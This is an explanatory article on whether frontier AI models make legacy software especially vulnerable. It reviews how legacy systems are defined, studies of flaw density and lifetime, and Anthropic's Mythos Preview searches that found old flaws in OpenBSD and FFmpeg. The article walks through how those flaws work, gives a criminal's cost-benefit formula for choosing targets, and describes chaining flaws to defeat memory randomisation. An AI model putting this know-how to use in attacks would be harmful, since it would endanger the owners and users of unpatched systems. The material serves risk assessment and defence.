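# AI cyber-offence against legacy software: capability, evidence and measurement

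## What counts as a legacy system and how software is attacked

AI cyber-offence against legacy software is the use of AI models to break into computer systems that are old or that their owners find hard to change. It became a concern of governments and financial regulators in 2026. On 7 April, the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that turned out to be unusually good at finding software flaws and building attacks that exploit them. On 25 June, the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, adopted a formal *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). "Frontier" models are the most advanced ones at a given time. In the longer analysis behind the warning, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial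 stability perspective* (2026), the board gives dependence on legacy systems as one reason defenders will gain less from such models than attackers, because the designers of those systems often did not have security in mind.

Many security specialists hold some version of this view, but it is hard to test as stated because "legacy" covers systems that have little in common and "attack" covers a series of different tasks.

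### Four kinds of system

A legacy system is a system still in use that is hard to change because of its age, lost knowledge, ended vendor support or the dependence of other systems on it. Software engineers have used the term in roughly this sense for thirty years. The survey *Cloud Migration Process A Survey Evaluation Framework and Open Challenges* (2020) quotes two definitions from 1995. Bennett's describes large and vital systems "that we don't know how to cope with", and Brodie and Stonebraker's covers any system that "significantly resists modification and evolution". Public debate uses the term more loosely and conflates at least four cases.

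Some old code is not legacy because its developers still maintain it well. OpenBSD, a free operating system with a strong reputation for security, still contains networking code from 1998. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in that code. But OpenBSD's developers know their code, anyone may read it, and they have already fixed the flaw.

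Vendors no longer issue security fixes for a product past its end of life. Dave McGinnis, who heads managed security services at IBM, gave the example of a Windows 3.11 machine in a corner that nobody wants to look at because it still works. Every published flaw in such a machine stays open permanently.

Legacy systems also include bespoke software written in old languages, such as a bank's central ledger in COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960. The computer running it may be new and fully supported by its vendor, but knowledge of the software has been lost over time. *Model-Driven Legacy System Modernization at Scale* (2026) attributes legacy status in industry less to obsolete technology than to the cost and risk of replacing a system that the business depends on and only a few people know well. An older survey, *A Survey of Reverse Engineering and Program Comprehension*,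 describes how the organisation eventually relies on the program to find out how its own processes work.

Operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment such as power plants and water works, is also hard to change because it has to keep running. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, mention fixed maintenance windows, firmware that only the vendor can alter, and uptime guarantees. Even when the manufacturer of a pump controller has a fix ready, the plant may have to wait months for the next shutdown to install it.

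Official definitions draw the line in different places. The UK government, in *Updated Definition of Legacy IT*, which it last revised on 17 August 2026, puts burden and risk at the centre and expressly sets age aside. A system is legacy if it fails any one of seven tests: support has ended, contracts have lapsed, too few people understand it, it no longer meets its users' needs, its hardware is unsuitable, it has persistent security weaknesses, or it relies on something else that is legacy. The Australian Signals Directorate (2024), the country's cyber-security and intelligence agency, applies a two-part test. The product must be past end of life or out of support, and it must also have some further drawback, such as being impractical to update, uneconomic or too risky. In CERT NZ's *Legacy systems*, New Zealand's computer emergency team simply equates the word with systems that a vendor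 no longer supports or an organisation no longer maintains. Applied to the four cases, the definitions part company:

| Case | UK government | Australian Signals Directorate | CERT NZ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old code in good hands (OpenBSD) | Not legacy | Not legacy | Not legacy |
| Product past end of life | Legacy | Legacy if it also has a further drawback | Legacy |
| Bank ledger in COBOL, vendor support in place | Legacy once too few staff understand it | Not legacy | Not legacy while the bank maintains it |
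| Industrial controller, vendor support in place | Legacy if, for example, known weaknesses persist | Not legacy | Not legacy while the plant maintains it |

The narrower tests leave out the bank's ledger, the sort of system that financial regulators worry about. That is a good reason to prefer defining legacy systems by how hard they are to change.

It is harder to classify a payroll application that a company wrote last year on top of a 20-year-old library (a ready-made block of code that many programs share). Under the seventh British test, the answer depends on whether the library is still supported. If its volunteers still publish fixes, neither the library nor the application is legacy. If the last maintainer has quit, the library is out of support, because the British rule also covers free software from open-source communities, and the application is legacy even though it is new. Under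 the difficulty-of-change definition, the application is legacy if the whole program depends on the library's quirks. If the company can swap the library for another in an afternoon, the application is exposed but not legacy.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on any of these systems has roughly five stages. The attacker first finds a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could use to make software do what its owner forbids. The attacker then builds an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability to gain a concrete effect, such as control of the machine. The distinction matters because many flaws only let an outsider crash a program, and Carlini and colleagues describe flaws for which even Mythos Preview could not produce a working exploit.

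The attacker must then get the exploit to its target over the internet, in an email attachment or through a supplier. An old controller on an isolated network may have many flaws and still be out of reach. The first machine compromised is seldom the attacker's goal, so the attacker moves through the network, collecting passwords and wider permissions, until they can reach the payment database or the control room. The attacker causes the intended effect, such as stolen records, encrypted files or a halted plant, only after getting there.

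Professionals divide the process more finely. ATT&CK, a public catalogue maintained by the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics". *When machines attack*, a Bank for International Settlements paper (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), describes them. Two concern preparation, and most of the others concern what an intruder does once inside: keeping a foothold, disabling security tools, stealing credentials, working out what the network contains, and copying data out. Finding and exploiting a flaw is, as the paper puts it, only one part of an attack, and attackers often skip it. The paper cites the 2026 breach report by the telecoms company Verizon, in which software vulnerabilities were the way in for 31% of breaches. That made them the most common route, well ahead of stolen credentials at 13%, but in about two thirds of breaches the attackers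 got in some other way.

### Flaws, tests and defences

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no fix exists. An N-day is publicly known but remains open on systems that haven't been fixed. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the updated software with the old version to find the weakness. Xiao and colleagues argue that this makes N-days in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. A system's exposure window is the time during which a working exploit exists and the system is still unfixed. For a product past its end of life, the window may never close, in which case an attacker doesn't need an undiscovered flaw.

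Many of the software flaws covered by the evidence are memory errors. In a memory-unsafe language such as C or C++, a programming error can make a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch. For example, a program might reserve space for ten characters, receive fourteen, and write the last four into the adjacent memory. An attacker who chooses those four characters may be able to control what the program does. Operating systems and browsers are written largely in C and C++. Memory-safe languages such as Rust check that data fits before writing it, but they allow exceptions for code that deals directly with hardware, and Carlini and colleagues report a flaw in one such exception.

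Fuzzing is automatic testing that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs and watches for crashes, which memory errors often cause. It can miss logic flaws, in which the program runs smoothly but does something its rules forbid, such as letting a stranger log in as administrator. The most important flaws in a bank's payment rules are probably logic flaws, so a good record of finding memory errors is weak evidence of an ability to find flaws of this kind.

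A mitigation is a built-in defence that makes a vulnerability harder to exploit without removing it. Many operating systems, for example, shuffle the positions of code and data in memory so that an attacker can't predict where they are, though Windows 3.11 predates this technique. Other mitigations only slow an attacker down by making the attack tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect these to weaken against models that can carry out tedious steps at scale, and they expect hard barriers, including memory shuffling, to hold up better. But the same post reports that Mythos Preview got past the shuffling in Linux by using one flaw to learn a location and another to write there. The strength of such a barrier therefore depends partly on how many other flaws the attacker can use.

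A language model on its own produces text. A scaffold is the software around it that supplies tools, instructions and repeated attempts. Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview used a simple scaffold that gave the model a short instruction and an isolated computer holding the program and its source code. The model was free to read the code, run it and test suspected flaws. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and another copy filtered out trivial reports. Any test result depends on the model, scaffold and budget together, and a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

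### Why obscure systems used to be safe

A shortage of skilled people once protected many of these systems. The ESRB describes finding critical vulnerabilities in commercial software as infrequent, labour-intensive work for highly skilled specialists, and says in its warning that experts needed days or weeks to write a usable exploit. Xiao and colleagues attribute the delay to a shortage of reverse engineers, who can work out what a program does from its compiled code. They cite a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant in which 16 of 25 known vulnerabilities took a month or more to exploit.

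People with such skills had to choose where to spend their time. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put the choice of a criminal who wants money into a deliberately crude formula:

value = (profit per exploit × number of users affected) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

They argue that the cost of an exploit falls more slowly than the number of users. An exploit for an application with 10,000 users costs less than one for an application with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. To use invented figures, if each affected user yields 50 cents, a $1 million exploit for the popular application brings in $5 million, a gain of $4 million. An exploit for the obscure application costs a hundredth as much, $10,000, but brings in only $5,000, so the criminal would lose $5,000. If that exploit cost $1,000 instead, the criminal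 would gain $4,000, and the application would be worth attacking even though nothing about it had changed. It is probably also easier to attack, since it has attracted few friendly experts either.

Model errors barely weaken this argument. If a tenth of attempted exploits fail because they target flaws that don't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the value. In May 2025, the paper still rated models below expert humans at finding and exploiting flaws, and based its case on cheap attacks against easy targets. Thirteen months later, the ESRB's warning described frontier models as rivalling leading experts.

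The formula describes the long tail of minor products well, but it fits some other legacy systems less well. A bank's ledger, for example, is a single installation with an enormous possible profit. If obscurity protected it, it did so because hardly anyone with criminal intentions could understand the system. Attacks on power or water systems may have no profit motive, and the model excludes states and saboteurs. Cheaper labour still widens these attackers' choice of targets, but the formula can't be used to estimate by how much.

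### The models behind the evidence

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June 2026 it released Claude Mythos 5, also in limited preview, and Claude Fable 5, a public version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. According to Crisanto and colleagues' timeline, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April and GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June. According to its own announcement, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. On 5 November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a few vetted security customers, with its highest cyber-risk rating, "Critical", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. At the end of November, Anthropic delayed its next model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards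 against unauthorised hacking, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

### The argument in six premises

Spelled out, the case that these models make legacy software especially dangerous to run has six premises:

1. Old code holds many undiscovered flaws.
2. AI models can find those flaws cheaply.
3. AI models can turn the flaws into working exploits.
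4. Lost source code and rare programming languages do not stop them.
5. AI models can carry an attack through a complex network to the systems that matter.
6. Owners cannot fix the flaws in time.

The ESRB asserts most of these premises, with varying confidence. It says the number of undiscovered vulnerabilities beneath the financial system is "presumably" large, which is an inference rather than a count. McGinnis of IBM argues the premise about source code most plainly. He imagines himself in front of the ancient machine without the source code, and reasons that anyone who can fix a flaw can also exploit it.

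If models can find flaws with little effort, build exploits and cross networks, they threaten new software as well as old. Legacy systems are especially at risk only if old code holds more flaws than new code, its owners are slower to repair it, or old languages and missing source code gave real protection that models now remove.

Some kinds of system are at risk even if not all six premises hold. OpenBSD publishes its source code and repairs flaws promptly, so its risk depends on how many flaws remain and how fast models find them. An unsupported Windows machine is exposed even if models never find a new flaw, because its published flaws have no fix. The risk to the COBOL ledger depends mainly on whether a model can understand a system that hardly any living programmer understands, and then reach the machine it runs on. The risk to a water works depends almost entirely on whether an attacker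 can cross from the office network to the pumps before the next maintenance window.

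## Whether old and complex software holds more undiscovered flaws

Old code almost certainly holds many undiscovered flaws in total, because organisations run so much of it that even a low rate of flaws per line produces a large number. But old software is a better place to look for flaws than new software only if it has more of them per line, and most measurements suggest it doesn't. Old C and C++ code that many people inspect seems to hold fewer undiscovered flaws per line than new code in the same languages. The measurements don't cover software that few people inspect, such as a bank's in-house ledger system.

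### Reasons to expect more flaws

The designers of much old software had little reason to think about attackers. A program written for a private network in a locked building could accept input without checking it, and it may still do so after someone connects it to the internet. The ESRB calls legacy systems hard to secure for this reason, but it does not compare their flaws with those of newer code.

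Programming language is a firmer reason to expect more flaws in old software. Google (2024) reported that memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android, its phone operating system, in 2019, around the time its developers began to favour memory-safe languages for new work. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of C and C++, against 0.2 per million lines of Rust. The Rust figure comes from a single flaw in five million lines, which the developers caught before release, and people have had less time to search Rust code because it is young. Even if another hundred such flaws turned up, the density would still be about fifty times lower than in C and C++. Old operating systems and network programs are mostly written in C and C++, so they are exposed to memory errors that much new software avoids. New C++ code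 is exposed to them too, so this evidence is more about language than age.

People also change old programs after the original programmers have left. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) traces a memory error that entered the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, in 2015. A cleanup of the error-handling code removed it about a year later, though nobody labelled it a security problem, and six months after that a new feature brought it back. In another case, several manufacturers' Bluetooth drivers lacked the same kind of check, an omission introduced by five separate changes over eight years. The kernel has active maintainers and a public record of every change. A company whose programmers have retired has less to go on when it alters a program, so it is probably more likely to make such mistakes.

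The connections between old and new systems may also hold undiscovered flaws. In iTnews' *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks* (April 2026), TJ Marlin, chief executive of the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, said that banks join state-of-the-art tools to decades-old software, and that the combination may open a large number of vulnerabilities. Marlin sells protection against such attacks, and he gave no measurements. The ESRB gives a reason to think that nobody has a complete record of these connections. EU rules on digital resilience require financial firms, with some exceptions, to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the board warns that the registers may miss dependencies further down the supply chain, including open-source components.

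The most direct evidence from banks comes from unnamed sources. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, published on 12 May 2026, Mythos Preview was finding several hundred to thousands of vulnerabilities of low to moderate severity at large US banks. This supports the claim about totals but is not evidence about density, because the sources did not separate old parts of the banks' systems from new ones or say how much code the model had examined.

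### What happened to the flaws in OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested whether software gets more secure with age. They chose OpenBSD because its developers put security first and keep a public record of every change. Their baseline was version 2.3, from May 1998. For each vulnerability reported over the next seven and a half years, they searched earlier versions of the source code by hand to find where it first appeared.

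Of the 140 vulnerabilities, 87 (62%) were already in the baseline version. At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the baseline, so the old code held about its proportional share of the flaws. By the end of the study, people had found 8.6 vulnerabilities per million lines of baseline code, 33 per million lines of code added in the next version, and none in the code added in some later versions. Ozment and Schechter place the baseline in the middle of the versions. The comparison makes the newest code look better because people had had the least time to search it.

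The old code also yielded fewer flaws as time went on. Researchers reported 58 vulnerabilities in it during the first half of the study and 28 during the second. A statistical model from reliability engineering estimated that reports had slowed from one every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found about 68% of the baseline's flaws. These figures imply that about 40 remained undiscovered in late 2005. The estimate is loose, because six of the seven models tested did not fit the data acceptably. But it makes the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD less surprising, because the flawed code dates from about the start of the study.

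Rescorla's earlier paper, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, was more pessimistic. His data could not rule out that people go on finding vulnerabilities in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods, as they would if the supply hardly shrank. He found no convincing decline for Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Ozment and Schechter object that his database often failed to record that older versions had a flaw too, which made flaws look younger than they were. This is a fair criticism of his dates, but it doesn't show that the three systems were improving. Nor can we assume that they improved because OpenBSD did, since its decline in vulnerabilities may be a result of its developers' unusual care.

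Later work has strengthened the finding for well-maintained software. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. They found that both became less vulnerable with time, but also that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. This second finding weakens the argument that old code is worse because it predates modern security practice.

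All of these studies share a weakness. The number of reports can fall because fewer flaws remain or because fewer people are looking, and vulnerability reports don't record how many hours people spent searching. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for the related Tomcat server. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of people committing fixes moved in proportion to the number of fixes. More developers may produce more fixes, or a wave of reports may draw in more developers, but the number of fixes evidently reflects in part how many people are working on them.

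### How quickly flaws disappear

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to get around this problem by measuring how long each flaw lasted instead of counting flaws. They defined a vulnerability's lifetime as the time between the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. They collected 5,914 vulnerabilities from 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++, including Linux, Firefox, the Chromium browser and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts internet traffic. For 1,171 of these, developers or other researchers had already identified the change that introduced the flaw. For the rest, the team estimated the date from the age of the lines that the fix touched. A single estimate can easily be off by two or three years, but the errors mostly cancel out, and the average on the test cases was only 117 days too long. The team therefore reported averages for groups of at least 20 vulnerabilities.

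The average lifetime was 1,501 days, or 4.1 years, and half the vulnerabilities lasted more than about three years. Projects differed a great deal. Chromium's flaws lasted 758 days on average, OpenSSL's 2,602, and those in the network-analysis tool tcpdump 3,169. The lifetimes closely followed an exponential distribution, the same pattern as radioactive decay. If L is the average lifetime, the share of flaws still present after t years is

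share remaining = e^(−t/L)

Google's often-repeated claim that five-year-old code has a vulnerability density 3.4 to 7.4 times lower than new code comes from this formula, not from counting flaws in five-year-old code. With the average lifetime of 4.1 years, e^(−5/4.1) is about 0.30, and 1/0.30 is roughly 3.4. With 2.5 years, which is closer to what Google saw in Android and Chromium, the result is 7.4.

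The calculation probably overstates the contrast, because the ages of fixed flaws depend on how fast the code grows as well as how fast people remove flaws. In a growing project, many flaws are young because much of the code is young. In Google's own simulation, the code base doubles every six years. If the flow of new flaws into the 11 projects had grown that fast, the true removal rate would be 1/4.1 − ln 2/6, or about 0.13 a year, and five-year-old code would be only about 1.9 times cleaner than new code. The same correction lowers the higher figure from 7.4 to about 4.1. Undiscovered flaws have no recorded lifetime, and leaving them out also makes removal look faster than it is.

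Another comparison in the same study better supports decay. Alexopoulos and colleagues dated the lines of code in Firefox, Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, and found that the average fixed vulnerability was younger than the average line. If years of fixing had made no difference, the two ages would roughly match, because people would find flaws in old and new lines alike. In Chromium the gap widened over time, which the team reads as a sign that the oldest parts are maturing, but they found no sign that developers were introducing fewer flaws. Across all the projects, the average age of fixed vulnerabilities rose by about 43 days a year, roughly in step with the age of the code.

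Android is the nearest thing to a real-world test. Google left most of its old C and C++ code in place and wrote more and more of its new code in memory-safe languages. According to Google, memory errors fell to a projected 36 in 2024, and their share of all Android vulnerabilities dropped from 76% to 24%, although most of the code was still memory-unsafe. Vander Stoep reports a share below 20% for 2025. If old code had kept yielding flaws at the same rate, the number of memory errors should hardly have fallen. Google was also working to make its old code safer during these years and says that this may have contributed, so the decline can't be attributed to ageing alone.

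### Why some flaws survive for decades

Under exponential decay, some flaws last much longer than the average. The table assumes the formula holds exactly and applies it to three measured averages and one invented figure for software that hardly anyone searches for flaws.

| Average lifetime of a flaw | Still present after 5 years | After 16 years | After 27 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years (Android and Chromium) | 14% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
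| 4.1 years (all 11 projects) | 30% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 7.1 years (OpenSSL) | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| 40 years (invented) | 88% | 67% | 51% |

The average for all 11 projects implies that about 14 in 10,000 flaws would last 27 years. Large programs have had thousands of flaws, so we should expect a few very old ones. The OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg, an audio and video processing library, are therefore not evidence against decay. The last two columns are extrapolations, because the exponential curve fits the data well only up to about 14 years.

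Unlike radioactive atoms, which decay on their own, a flaw disappears only when someone finds it or happens to rewrite the code around it. The rate at which flaws disappear therefore depends on who is searching and with what tools. Among the vulnerabilities whose origin Alexopoulos and colleagues knew for certain, four of the five longest-lived were memory errors in Linux that had survived for more than 13 years. A fuzzer found two of them in the code that handles USB devices. Its users had reported one batch of USB flaws in 2017 and found another in 2019 when they resumed the work. Other researchers then imitated USB devices in software and found more flaws in versions of Linux that fuzzers had already tested extensively.

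A drop in discoveries may therefore mean only that the current method has found most of the flaws it can. A better method can find more in old code, and an AI model that reads source code might do so in programs that have been fuzzed for years. This is the main reason not to be too reassured by the decay curves, which describe the results of past search methods.

The type of flaw matters less. Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant link between a flaw's type and its lifetime within Linux, Firefox or Chromium. In programs that get plenty of attention, errors in access rules therefore do not seem to stay hidden longer than memory errors. Memory errors seem to outlast faults in permissions and logins when all 11 projects are pooled, but the difference comes from the mix of projects.

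There is no reason to expect undiscovered flaws to become rarer as software ages unless people are looking for them. Alexopoulos and colleagues consider the objection that old code looks clean because nobody examines it, and reply that they don't believe the search for flaws differs drastically between old code and even older code. That may well be right for Linux or Firefox, though it is a belief rather than a finding. It can't be extended to closed, bespoke software such as a bank's private ledger, which could not qualify for their sample. To be included, a project needed at least 100 catalogued vulnerabilities and a consistent procedure for handling them, which means that many people were already looking for flaws in it.

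Decades of daily use clean up such software to some extent by exposing the errors that ordinary transactions trigger, but not those that appear only when someone deliberately sends malformed input. If hardly anyone has tried that, the last row of the table is a better guide than the first three, and two thirds of the original flaws might still be there after 16 years. The 40-year average is invented, and the true figure for a given bank could be much lower or higher.

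Steven Christey, who researched vulnerabilities at MITRE, argued in *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity* (2006) that a long history of bugs is weak evidence of how secure a product is today. He thought better indicators were how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complicated the latest flaws were. His example was Sendmail, an old email program with a poor reputation whose newly found flaws had by then become complex and hard to spot. By the same reasoning, a ledger with no published vulnerabilities deserves little trust if no capable outsider has ever examined it.

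### Size, change and dependencies

Complexity is separate from age. The program in a 30-year-old pump controller may be small enough for one engineer to read in a week, while a banking app from last year may rely on hundreds of outside libraries. Complexity can also mean several things, some of which predict flaws better than others.

Larger software may hold more flaws because more code gives programmers more room for error. Ozment and Schechter compared the amount of new or altered code in each of eight OpenBSD versions with the number of vulnerabilities people found in it within four years. The correlation was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, but with only eight versions this could easily have been chance (p = 0.18). Version 2.9 added or altered 2.2 million lines, although renamed files inflated that count, and people had found four vulnerabilities in them by the end of the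 study. They had found 14 in the roughly 0.4 million lines from version 2.4. Those lines included OpenSSL and a program for managing encryption keys, which interest both attackers and researchers, so they probably received far more scrutiny per line. Eight versions of one operating system are too few to rule out an effect of size, but they show that the purpose of the code and the attention it gets can outweigh it.

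The rate of change has better support as a predictor of flaws. Xiaogang Zhu and Marcel Böhme concluded that testers with limited resources find the most flaws by fuzzing recently changed code. Alexopoulos and colleagues cite this work but agree only in part, because a significant number of flaws are very old and may affect many legacy systems.

A program that nobody changes keeps its existing flaws but gains no new ones. A payroll system that staff amend every year for new tax rules gains flaws at roughly the rate of new code, and the people changing it may understand the surrounding program poorly. If so, the worst case is old code that its owner can't replace and has to keep changing. The studies of well-maintained projects can't confirm this, because their developers generally do understand the code they are changing.

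Dependencies affect risk in ways that flaw density doesn't measure. The ESRB points out that financial institutions often use the same or very similar technology, so a flaw in a common library or supplier could expose many of them at once. Shared code may have no more flaws per line than other code, but each flaw is more useful to an attacker. Links between systems can also create vulnerabilities that don't belong to any one program. Suppose an old ledger accepts any account number because the bank's terminals used to check whether the user was entitled to that account. The bank then connects a mobile app whose developers assume that the ledger does the checking. Each program works as its developers intended, but a customer can now read a stranger's account. Studies like that of Alexopoulos and colleagues, which trace a flaw to a change in one project's code, would miss this vulnerability.

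The argument that complex software holds more undiscovered flaws is therefore most plausible where the measurements are weakest. Banks' experience with Mythos Preview supports it to some degree. Reuters' sources described the model as expert at chaining lower-risk weaknesses into a high-risk one, and a large patchwork of systems offers more weaknesses to combine. But the sources gave no examples, and chaining also works in new systems.

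### How much old code is in use

Much of the code in actively maintained software is old. Ozment and Schechter found that at least 61% of OpenBSD's code had not changed in seven and a half years. This figure is a minimum because their method counted a line as new even if only a variable name had changed. In Android, most of the code was still in memory-unsafe languages five years after the shift to safer ones began.

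Counting legacy systems across a government or an industry is harder because the total depends on the definition of "legacy". When applications rely on an abandoned library, a British count can include all of them as well as the library, while a New Zealand count can include only the library. Neither count measures the number of flaws. A department could sharply reduce its British count by replacing the library, but this would not remove the flaws in the applications' own code.

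## How well models find unknown flaws in old code

AI models can find flaws in old programs that decades of fuzzing and close expert review missed. Anthropic's searches of two such programs cost roughly $10,000 and $20,000. It is much less clear how many of the flaws are serious, because software maintainers have rated them less severe than the models did. Published counts of these flaws also don't separate old code from new. Nearly all of the counts cover open-source software, so they are weak evidence about private code such as a bank's ledger software.

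### How the April search worked

In Anthropic's scaffold, many instances of Mythos Preview searched an isolated copy of each project, with one file assigned to each instance. To decide which files to search first, Carlini and colleagues had the model rate each one from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins would get a 5. Each search ended with either a report that the model had found nothing or a description of a flaw and an input that triggered it. Another instance then checked any reported flaw.

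The team concentrated on memory errors, partly because software can confirm them. AddressSanitizer monitors a running program and reports when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. If the model reports a memory error and supplies an input, running the program on that input with AddressSanitizer shows whether the error is real. The team sent Mozilla 112 Firefox flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all 112 were real.

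No such tool can confirm that a bank's program has credited interest to the wrong customer, because someone has to know the bank's rules to recognise the error. The April results therefore come from the kind of flaw that is easiest to verify, in projects whose source code anyone can read.

### The OpenBSD flaw

The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was in its code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. TCP numbers every byte it sends, and the receiving machine confirms what has arrived. If something in the middle is missing, the receiver can confirm the parts on either side of the gap. OpenBSD added this option in 1998. The sender keeps a list of the gaps. When a new confirmation covers all or part of a gap, the sender deletes or shortens that gap's entry. If the confirmation reveals another gap, the sender adds it to the end of the list.

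Carlini and colleagues describe two errors in this code that looked harmless. Before changing the list, OpenBSD checked that the end of the confirmed range made sense, but not the start. The missing check usually makes no difference, because confirming bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as confirming bytes 1 to 10.

The other error involved a confirmation that deleted the only gap on the list and also added a new one. OpenBSD would try to attach the new gap to the entry it had just deleted, and the whole machine would crash. This required the confirmed range to start no later than the start of the gap but also after the last byte already confirmed, which is impossible with ordinary numbers.

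TCP's sequence numbers return to zero after about 4.3 billion, much as a clock starts again after twelve. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works when the numbers are close together, but fails when they are about half a cycle apart, like times six hours apart on a clock, because either could be the earlier one. Genuine confirmations are never that far from the data they refer to, but OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could choose one so distant that both comparisons came out true.

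Human reviewers could easily have missed this flaw. Someone who noticed the missing check would probably have dismissed it as harmless, and someone who noticed the faulty list operation would have seen that it ran only under a condition that looked impossible. To find the flaw, a reviewer had to consider both errors together and remember how the numbers wrap around. A fuzzer would have needed to set up a connection with exactly one gap and then hit a narrow band of values among 4.3 billion, which random changes to network messages would rarely do.

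The most critical flaw the search found in OpenBSD let a remote attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answered over TCP. This could take down a company's network, but it did not give the attacker control of the machine or access to its data.

### The FFmpeg flaw

FFmpeg's flaw was in its code for H.264, a common video format. An H.264 frame is divided into one or more slices, and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs to read a neighbouring block, but only if that block belongs to the same slice. It therefore keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to.

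Each entry in the table can hold a number up to 65,535. FFmpeg first fills the table with 65,535 to mark every position as not yet part of a slice. The counter that numbers the slices can go past 65,535. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so the counter never gets near that value. But someone could construct a frame with so many slices that one of them was numbered 65,535. FFmpeg would then treat an empty position as part of that slice, treat a block that didn't exist as a real neighbour, and write outside the memory it had reserved.

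The marker dates from 2003, when developers first added H.264 support, but it did no harm until they reorganised the code in 2010. This probably helps explain why people missed the flaw. Filling a table with this value is standard practice in C, and reviewers of the 2010 change would have had to ask whether a seven-year-old marker was still safe. The flaw is also an example of the risk in changing old code, although this project was active and well tested.

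Fuzzing was poorly suited to this flaw, even though researchers have written papers on how to fuzz media libraries like FFmpeg. Modern fuzzers mostly keep an altered input if it makes the program run code that earlier inputs didn't reach. A frame with 1,000 slices runs much the same code as a frame with 10, so the fuzzer has little indication that adding slices brings it closer to a crash. A model that reads the code can notice that the counter can hold larger numbers than the table, and work out what happens when the counter reaches the table's limit.

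Carlini and colleagues do not consider this flaw critical. It lets an attacker write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The FFmpeg and OpenBSD cases are strong evidence of the model's ability to reason about code, but much weaker evidence about the danger of the flaws it finds.

### What a search costs

The OpenBSD search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000, or at most $20 a run on average. The run that found the TCP flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure is misleading because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone who wants a comparable flaw has to pay for the unsuccessful runs too.

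The same search also produced several dozen other findings, all less serious than the TCP flaw. If there were 40, the average cost would be about $500 per finding, excluding the cost of having people check the reports. The FFmpeg search cost about $10,000 for several hundred runs and found several other important flaws, some in code for newer video formats.

These prices are low for a well-known target but not for every target. In the earlier example of a criminal choosing between applications, an exploit for the obscure one brought in only $5,000, so a $10,000 search would lose money. But smaller programs have fewer files to search. A search of 100 runs at $20 each would cost $2,000 and could pay for itself if it found a flaw that was cheap to exploit.

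### How many flaws the models have found

After April, Anthropic searched on a much larger scale. Its 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported 23,019 suspected flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the top two of four severity levels. By then, people had checked 1,752 of these, nearly all at six outside security firms. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. From these rates, Anthropic estimated that the search had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

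Anthropic (2026) has since kept a running count on a public dashboard. The table's May figures for reports to maintainers come from the dashboard's first version, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people before reporting | 1,752 (high and critical only) | 6,376 (all severities) |
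| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the top row includes every distinct crash or suspicion the models produced, before anyone checked it, so it is not a count of vulnerabilities. By November, the outside firms had reviewed only about a sixth of these. Another 3,225 reports had gone straight to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic warns that they may include false alarms.

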